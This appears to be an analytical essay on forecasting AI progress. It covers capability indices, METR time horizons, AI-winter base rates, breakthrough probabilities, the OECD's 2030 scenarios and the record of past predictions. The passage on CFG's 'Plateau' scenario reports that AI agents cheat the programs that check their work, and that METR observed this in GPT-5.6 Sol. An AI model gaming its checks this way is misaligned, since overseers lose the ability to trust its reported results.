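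Epoch AI now uses a different scale for the ECI. On that scale, the best models have gained 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with six points a year for models without reasoning. There may also have been a small jump at the start. The score rose from 136.6 for o1-mini to 142.7 for o1 three months later, a gain that would have taken a year at the slower rate. That put o1 about nine months ahead of the slower trend, though the margins of error allow anything from about three to 18 months.

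In April 2026 Epoch AI tested more formally whether progress had sped up. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier part of each record and checked how well they predicted the following months. For the ECI, METR's time horizons and an index of mathematics benchmarks, the best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast. Several smoothly accelerating curves did almost as well, so we can't tell from the data how sudden the change was.

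The fourth measure, WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted it best. This benchmark gives models only five attempts to submit working code and doesn't let them use other tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning hasn't focused on working under such restrictions. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a change. But the three measures that accelerated mostly cover programming and mathematics, where reinforcement learning works best, so progress on other kinds of task may not have accelerated as much.

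### Did each company speed up once?

In its November assessment of Anthropic, METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR, which had access to internal data, thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research.

nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running collection of posts that began that year, offered another explanation after METR published its assessment. The overall ECI trend roughly doubled its slope in 2024, but nostalgebraist points out that this was really an acceleration of OpenAI's models, which then led the field for a while. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, when their slope also roughly doubled. Since Anthropic had been improving a little faster to begin with, it then caught up with OpenAI and took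 the lead.

If AI-assisted research had added a second speed-up to the one in 2024, the best models should now be improving about four times as fast as before reasoning models, but they aren't. nostalgebraist therefore suspects that OpenAI and Anthropic sped up for the same reason, large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, and that Anthropic adopted it later. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's 2024 speed-up, because the agents were too weak then.

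The argument has a gap. Anthropic released its first reasoning model in February 2025, well before the company's trend changed, so nostalgebraist has to assume that Anthropic expanded reasoning training only later that year. METR also saw evidence that nostalgebraist could not. Still, the earlier, similar change is a good reason not to attribute the later one to AI assistance just because agents had become useful by then.

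There is also some doubt about whether Anthropic's progress changed slope or jumped. The forum user dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart of the company's models in several ways. One version shows a jump when Anthropic introduced Mythos, a larger family of models, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before. METR had argued against a jump alone, but this combination fit the points quite well. If this is right, part of the apparent doubling is a one-off gain from building a bigger model.

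Google DeepMind's internal capability index rose at a steady rate, with no significant speed-up, even though AI wrote most of the company's production code, according to *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (Decrypt, October 2026). Its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and organisational investment. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute.

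Google's result counts against the idea that AI assistance speeds up progress wherever researchers use it heavily. But *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, November 2026) reports that Koray Kavukcuoglu, who leads Google DeepMind, said using AI to help build its successors was a major factor in recent gains.

### Task lengths inside the companies

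AI does much worse on ordinary work inside companies than on METR's tasks. Ramez Naam calculates that METR's trend implies task lengths 133 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure.

By OpenAI's own figures, its agents succeeded on 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks in October, which suggests a rough 50% time horizon of a little over two hours. Their horizon on METR's tasks was about 40 hours, about 17 times as long. That gap is much smaller than Naam's but still very large.

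The agents' success rate was low, but it rose from 23% in March to 46% in October rather than reaching a plateau. If success falls with task length as in the example above, where β was 0.6, this rise means their time horizon doubled about 1.7 times in seven months, or once every four months. That is close to METR's recent trend. A β of 0.6 also makes the 80% time horizon about a fifth as long as the 50% one, which matches METR's original study. Nobody knows whether the same value applies to work at OpenAI, where the mix of tasks also changes.

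At one doubling every four months, a 17-fold gap means AI would be able to do real work of a given length about 16 months after it could do benchmark tasks of the same length. With Naam's 133-fold gap, the delay would be about 28 months. But if the gap is widening, as Naam believes, AI is improving more slowly at real work than at benchmarks, and the delay will grow.

### Which measures flattened, changed slope or jumped?

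| Measure | What happened | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's pretraining loss, 2023–2025 | Plateau | A new tokenizer may have hidden some progress |
| OpenAI's pretraining loss, 2026 | Four to ten times steeper | It may be a backlog that will run out |
| Anthropic's pretraining loss | Steady fall, perhaps steeper in 2026 | Few details are public |
| METR's time horizons | Steeper since about 2023 or 2024 | Few people have timed the longest tasks |
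| ECI | Small jump in 2024, then about twice as steep | It depends heavily on mathematics and programming |
| WeirdML V2 | Steady | There are few early results |
| Anthropic's capability scores, late 2025 | About twice as steep, perhaps with a jump | Most of the evidence is secret |
| Google DeepMind's internal index | Steady | Outsiders can't check it |
| OpenAI's internal research tasks, 2026 | Rising from a low level | The mix of tasks changes |

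The only clear plateau is in OpenAI's pretraining loss, and it lasted almost three years. OpenAI's capability scores rose faster than before during the same period, so one method stalled while another advanced. The plateau apparently ended when the company solved a problem with its training runs. Within weeks of the November 2024 reports, it was clear that progress had not halted in general, and by early 2026 it was clear that pretraining had not reached a permanent limit.

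None of the jumps was close to ten years' worth of earlier progress. Changes in the rate of progress have mattered more, because a doubled rate adds extra progress every year, while a jump worth nine months of progress adds it only once. These measures could still miss a plateau in abilities that are hard to score, such as the research judgement METR has only begun to test.

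## How should a forecast allow for stalls and jumps?

AI's time horizons were still doubling about every four months up to November 2026, but a forecast also has to cover the years after that. One way to allow for a stall is to extend the trend and estimate the chance of an interruption from history. Another is to guess how many breakthroughs AI still needs and how often they happen. A third is to describe several possible futures without saying how likely each one is.

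### A base rate from the AI winters

A base rate is how often something has happened in similar cases. A summer workshop at Dartmouth College launched AI as a field in 1956. If the first AI winter lasted from 1974 to 1980 and the second from 1987 to 2000, they cover 19 of the 70 years since then, a base rate of 27%.

The 27% is the chance that a year picked at random falls in a winter. A forecaster who starts from a boom needs the chance that a new winter begins. Two winters began during the 51 years when AI wasn't already in one, or about 4% a year. At that rate, the chance of a new winter within ten years is 1 − e^(−10 × 2/51), or 32%.

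Over a shorter period, allowing for winters hardly changes the forecast. A time horizon of 40 hours that doubles every four months would reach 2,000 hours, about a working year, in a little under two years. The chance of a winter starting before then would be about 7%.

But two events are far too few to estimate a rate. With a count of two, the usual 95% interval for the yearly rate is about 0.5% to 14%, so the chance of a new winter within ten years could be from 5% to 76%. The dates are also disputed. If the second winter ended in 1993, the share of years spent in a winter falls from 27% to 17%. If Haigh is right that the first winter never happened, the share is 19%, and with both changes it is 9%.

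AI winters are also a poor proxy for stalls in progress, because they are periods of low funding and interest. TD-Gammon appeared during a winter, while OpenAI's pretraining loss stayed nearly flat for almost three years during a boom.

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, suggest testing models of this kind by asking whether they would still have held if history had gone slightly differently in some way the model ignores. They think Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of components on a chip, does well on this test, because it seems to need little more than a market economy and no major catastrophe. The base rate does badly, because there might have been only one AI winter, or none, if Congress had not restricted military research funding during the Vietnam War, or if Japan had not alarmed Washington into spending on AI in the 1980s.

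### Counting the missing breakthroughs

Armstrong and Sotala also distinguish between predicting "grind", which takes lots of work and money, and predicting insight. People can estimate grind fairly well. For example, video games involve a lot of creative work, yet their announced release dates are seldom wildly wrong. But mathematicians rarely try to predict when someone will solve a major problem.

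Armstrong and Sotala's examples were the Riemann hypothesis, about the distribution of prime numbers, and the question of whether P equals NP. They took the age of the Riemann hypothesis as a hint that a proof was probably not close. Mathematicians found one 14 years later, in November 2026, with the help of AI. P versus NP is still open. People knew exactly what a solution to either problem would have to prove, but nobody can yet state the insights that AI may be missing.

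A forecaster can still estimate how long breakthroughs take on average, by treating them as random events that arrive at a steady rate. Let m be the average number expected in a given period. Divide the period into n short intervals, each with a chance m/n of a breakthrough. The chance that all of them pass without one is (1 − m/n)^n, which approaches e^(−m) as the intervals get shorter. The same reasoning gives the chance of exactly k breakthroughs, known as the Poisson formula:

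P(k) = e^(−m) × m^k / k!

Here k! is k × (k − 1) × … × 1, and 0! is 1.

Suppose breakthroughs come once every five years on average and AI needs two more. Over ten years the expected number, m, is 2, so the chance of no breakthrough is e^(−2), or 13.5%, and the chance of exactly one is 2e^(−2), or 27.1%. AI falls short in both cases, which leaves about a 59% chance that it gets at least two.

If research runs twice as fast, m is 4. The chance of none is then 1.8%, the chance of exactly one is 7.3%, and the chance of two or more is about 91%.

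| Breakthroughs needed | Chance within ten years, one every five years | Chance if research runs twice as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86% | 98% |
| 2 | 59% | 91% |
| 3 | 32% | 76% |
| 4 | 14% | 57% |
| 5 | 5% | 37% |

The answer depends mostly on the number of breakthroughs needed, which is a guess. Raising it from one to five cuts the chance from 86% to 5%. LeCun, Marcus, Chollet and Sutskever each describe what is missing differently, and they could be describing four separate breakthroughs or the same one. Someone who thinks current methods are enough would put the number at zero.

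The calculation still shows how uneven progress can be even at a constant underlying rate. If breakthroughs came once every five years on average, about one decade in seven would have none, and about one in seven would have four or more. A decade without a breakthrough therefore wouldn't prove that the field had run out of ideas, nor would a decade with four prove that it had permanently sped up.

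The rate is also a guess. Hobbs and colleagues write that it may be reasonable to expect innovations on the scale of the transformer within five years. If such innovations arrive once every five years on average, the chance of at least one in that time is 63%. Their evidence is how quickly the compute needed for a given performance fell from 2012 to 2023. But many small improvements could have produced that trend, so we can't infer from it how often large ones arrive.

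Being unsure about the rate of breakthroughs makes a long wait more likely. If breakthroughs come once every five years on average, the chance of still lacking the second after 20 years is 9%. Suppose instead that the average is equally likely to be one every two and a half years or one every ten. The chance of having both within ten years stays at about 59%, but the chance of still lacking the second after 20 years rises to 20%, almost all of it from the slower rate.

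METR's assessment of Anthropic is some evidence that the speed of research has doubled, although EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR cited no decisive evidence that AI was the cause. Even if AI caused the whole speed-up, scores can rise twice as fast without breakthroughs coming twice as often. AI agents are better at carrying out experiments than at judging which ideas matter, so they may speed up routine work more than breakthroughs.

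### The OECD's four scenarios for 2030

Hobbs and colleagues describe four possible futures instead of guessing a rate of progress. The last column of the table gives the length of software task that AI could complete at least half the time in mid-2030.

| Scenario | What would cause it | Historical comparison | Software tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress Stalls | Existing methods reach their limits and no major innovation replaces them, or investment collapses | Passenger aircraft, whose speed levelled off at about 500 knots around 1960 | 4 hours |
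| Progress Slows | Researchers have made the easy gains, and bigger training runs bring less | Antibiotics, which scientists discovered much faster from the 1940s to the 1960s than afterwards | 2 days |
| Progress Continues | Scaling or new algorithms keep bringing gains at the past rate | Moore's law | 24 days |
| Progress Accelerates | Scaling continues, researchers find new methods, and AI does more of the research | DNA sequencing, whose cost fell faster than exponentially from 2000 to 2020 | Over a month |

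The task lengths illustrate the scenarios but are not evidence for them. For the stall, Hobbs and colleagues doubled the 2025 time horizon and held it there. For the slowdown, they made each doubling take 30% longer. They kept the doubling time constant in "Progress Continues" and shortened it by 10% with each doubling in "Progress Accelerates". A day in these task lengths seems to mean 24 hours, since eight doublings from a little over two hours give roughly 24 such days.

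Hobbs and colleagues also score nine abilities from 1 to 5, where 5 is roughly human level. AI's scores stay at 2 or 3 in the stall scenario and reach 3 or 4 in "Progress Continues". AI matches people at language, problem solving and the other cognitive abilities only in "Progress Accelerates". So AI could still be short of human level in 2030 even after five years of rapid progress.

Hobbs and colleagues assigned no probabilities to the four scenarios because they thought the evidence was too uncertain. They interviewed nine experts, whose expectations for 2030 mostly matched "Progress Slows" and "Progress Continues". All nine considered a wide range of outcomes plausible and had little confidence in their own predictions. The scenarios also don't cover every possibility. For instance, AI could advance rapidly until 2027 and then plateau.

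This caution is honest, but it makes the scenarios less useful. A government can check whether its plans would work in all four futures, but it can't tell how much to spend on preparing for each. Readers may also give the four scenarios equal weight, which would put the chance of a stall at 25% only because there are four of them.

Hobbs and colleagues give one argument that a halt is less likely than a slowdown. Researchers will probably find some useful innovations by 2030, and even disappointing gains from scaling and reasoning training would be progress. Technical limits alone would halt progress only if scaling, reasoning training and the search for new methods all failed at about the same time.

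### How does 2026 compare with the stall scenario?

AI has already exceeded the stall scenario in software. Before the OECD published the paper in February 2026, METR had estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at almost five hours, above the scenario's four-hour ceiling. METR changed its tasks in January, which raised GPT-5's time horizon by 55%. Raising the ceiling by the same percentage would put it at about six hours. The working week that Faisal reports for GPT-6 Astra is more than six times the adjusted ceiling.

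Software progress has also been faster than in the other three scenarios. GPT-5 had a time horizon of 214 minutes in August 2025. With one doubling every seven months from then, the leading model would have reached about 16 hours by November 2026, or about 20 hours if each doubling had also taken 10% less time than the last. It actually reached about 40 hours. That estimate is uncertain, but it would have to be too high by a very large factor to fit the stall scenario.

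Other abilities are harder to compare. Hobbs and colleagues describe a variant of the stall called "AI as a Narrow Tool", in which AI gets better at coding and mathematics but at little else. That partly fits 2026, when METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. But AI in this variant also can't string tasks together over long periods, which the leading models now do in software.

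The think tank CFG published a more specific forecast of a halt. In the "Plateau" scenario of its *Advanced AI possible futures*, a "data wall" limits progress by 2026, models still make mistakes in basic reasoning, US investment stalls, and AI agents learn to cheat the programs that check their work. METR found such cheating when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol, but the data wall has not stopped progress, and investment has grown enormously.

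These results are evidence against a stall that began at the end of 2025. They are much weaker evidence about whether one will begin in 2027, because progress can look normal before a stall.

### The record of AI predictions

Since 1950, forecasters have been predicting when human-level AI will arrive. Armstrong and Sotala collected 257 of their predictions about AI and could reduce 95 of these to a single date for human-level AI, usually by taking a stated year or the middle of a range. Two forecasts made at about the same time often gave dates 50 years apart.

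Many forecasters chose a date about 20 years away. Of the 62 predictions that Armstrong and Sotala labelled as expert, 21 put AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the other 33. The 15 predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala found little support for the popular theory that people predict AI will arrive just before they die. Of the 55 forecasters whose life expectancy they could estimate, only 12 chose a date within five years of their expected death.

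Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts were no better at predicting AI than anyone else, but their comparison was mistaken. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that they had misread a column in their spreadsheet as showing who was an expert. The column recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority instead of a model or an argument. As a result, Ray Kurzweil, I. J. Good and Rodney Brooks were each counted as both an expert and a non-expert. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had made this error.

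Armstrong then sorted the predictions by the forecaster's occupation. The preference for dates 10 to 25 years away remained, but its strength varied a great deal. AI researchers chose such dates 27% of the time, compared with 47% for futurists and 54% for people working specifically on general AI. The data were sparse, so these percentages are rough.

Armstrong and Sotala suggest that such forecasts are poor because someone who predicts AI in 20 years, unlike a weather forecaster, gets no quick feedback to learn from. The later paper *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2014) concluded from case studies that experts were generally overconfident and that models did better than expert judgement.

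The failed predictions are a good reason to distrust a date that comes from intuition and to widen the range around it. They are not a good reason to expect stalls, because they can't show whether forecasters as a group are too optimistic or too pessimistic. Every one of them was too early, but human-level AI did not exist in 2012, so a prediction could have failed by then only by being too early. A prediction of 2100 might turn out to be 60 years too late, and nobody could have known it yet.

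### Cotra's forecast for 2026

Ajeya Cotra's forecast could be checked much sooner. On 14 January 2026 she predicted the longest time horizon that METR would report by the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, with a 60% chance that the figure would fall between 15 and 40 hours. Extending the trend since 2019 gave a little under 20 hours, but she set her median higher because progress might recently have sped up.

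By 5 March Cotra considered this forecast much too conservative, because Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours. METR had 19 software tasks that it estimated would take a person more than eight hours, and the model solved 14 of them at least some of the time, including four reliably. With ten months left in the year, she no longer found it plausible that AI would still fail half the time at 24-hour tasks by the end of December. Her new guess for the end of the year was a time horizon of over 100 hours, if anyone could measure it.

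So far, her March correction looks further off than her January forecast. Models had reached 40 hours by November, which is 1.7 times her January median and at the top of her original range, but less than half her March guess. At the recent pace, they would reach only about 50 hours by the end of December. The comparison is rough, because METR has changed its tasks and the longest estimates have wide margins of error. She gave the recent speed-up too little weight in January, then seems to have overreacted in March to a single, very uncertain measurement.

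Cotra had erred in the other direction a year earlier, overestimating 2025 progress on almost every benchmark she forecast. The main exception was FrontierMath, where o3's jump came a week after she registered her prediction. A forecaster can therefore overestimate progress on most benchmarks and still be surprised by a jump on one of them.

*METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about METR's January update, put growth at about tenfold a year and predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of compute. The reasoning is sound. A company that uses 1% of its training compute for reinforcement learning can increase that amount many times over just by changing the split. Once the share is large, the amount can grow only as fast as total compute. But this argument doesn't establish when growth will slow, and in November it was still about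 tenfold a year.

Cotra also describes how time horizons could jump without any new breakthrough. People usually split a year-long software project into pieces that take days or weeks. If AI agents could do the same, a model that handled 80-hour tasks might be able to handle projects of almost any length. Difficulty would then level off for tasks longer than 80 hours, much as Nguyen and Fithian found it does for tasks of two to 30 minutes. Cotra doubts that splitting will fully work, because dividing up a six-month project well might take two months.

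Two other groups brought their forecasts forward. AI Futures' *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved one forecaster's median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group defines this as AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it for software. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* raises the chance of fully automating AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%. These updates are not fully independent, since AI Futures relied partly on the same METR results as Cotra. Naam calculates that an older AI Futures scenario, *AI 2027*, implied task lengths more than 100 times those that OpenAI and Google measured in their own work.

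In January, Cotra put the chance of full automation of AI research by the end of 2026 at 10%. Some colleagues thought that was high, but by March it seemed about right to her again. She still thought automation would be difficult and was much more likely within three to five years, but for the first time she saw no solid trend that ruled it out sooner. In October, OpenAI's agents were still failing more than half of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that staff gave them.

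In January, a forecaster could have given some weight to each of several trends instead of choosing one. Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of just under five hours. After a year, that would grow to about 16 hours if it doubled every seven months, or about 48 if it doubled every 3.6 months, and it would stay near five in a stall. The forecast would have covered a wide range, including what happened, and the forecaster could have adjusted the weights as each new model came out. By November, the forecaster would have moved nearly all the weight for software to the fast trend. For 2027, the forecaster would still need to add back some chance of a stall, but couldn't work out precisely how much from the two winters or from a guess at the missing breakthroughs.
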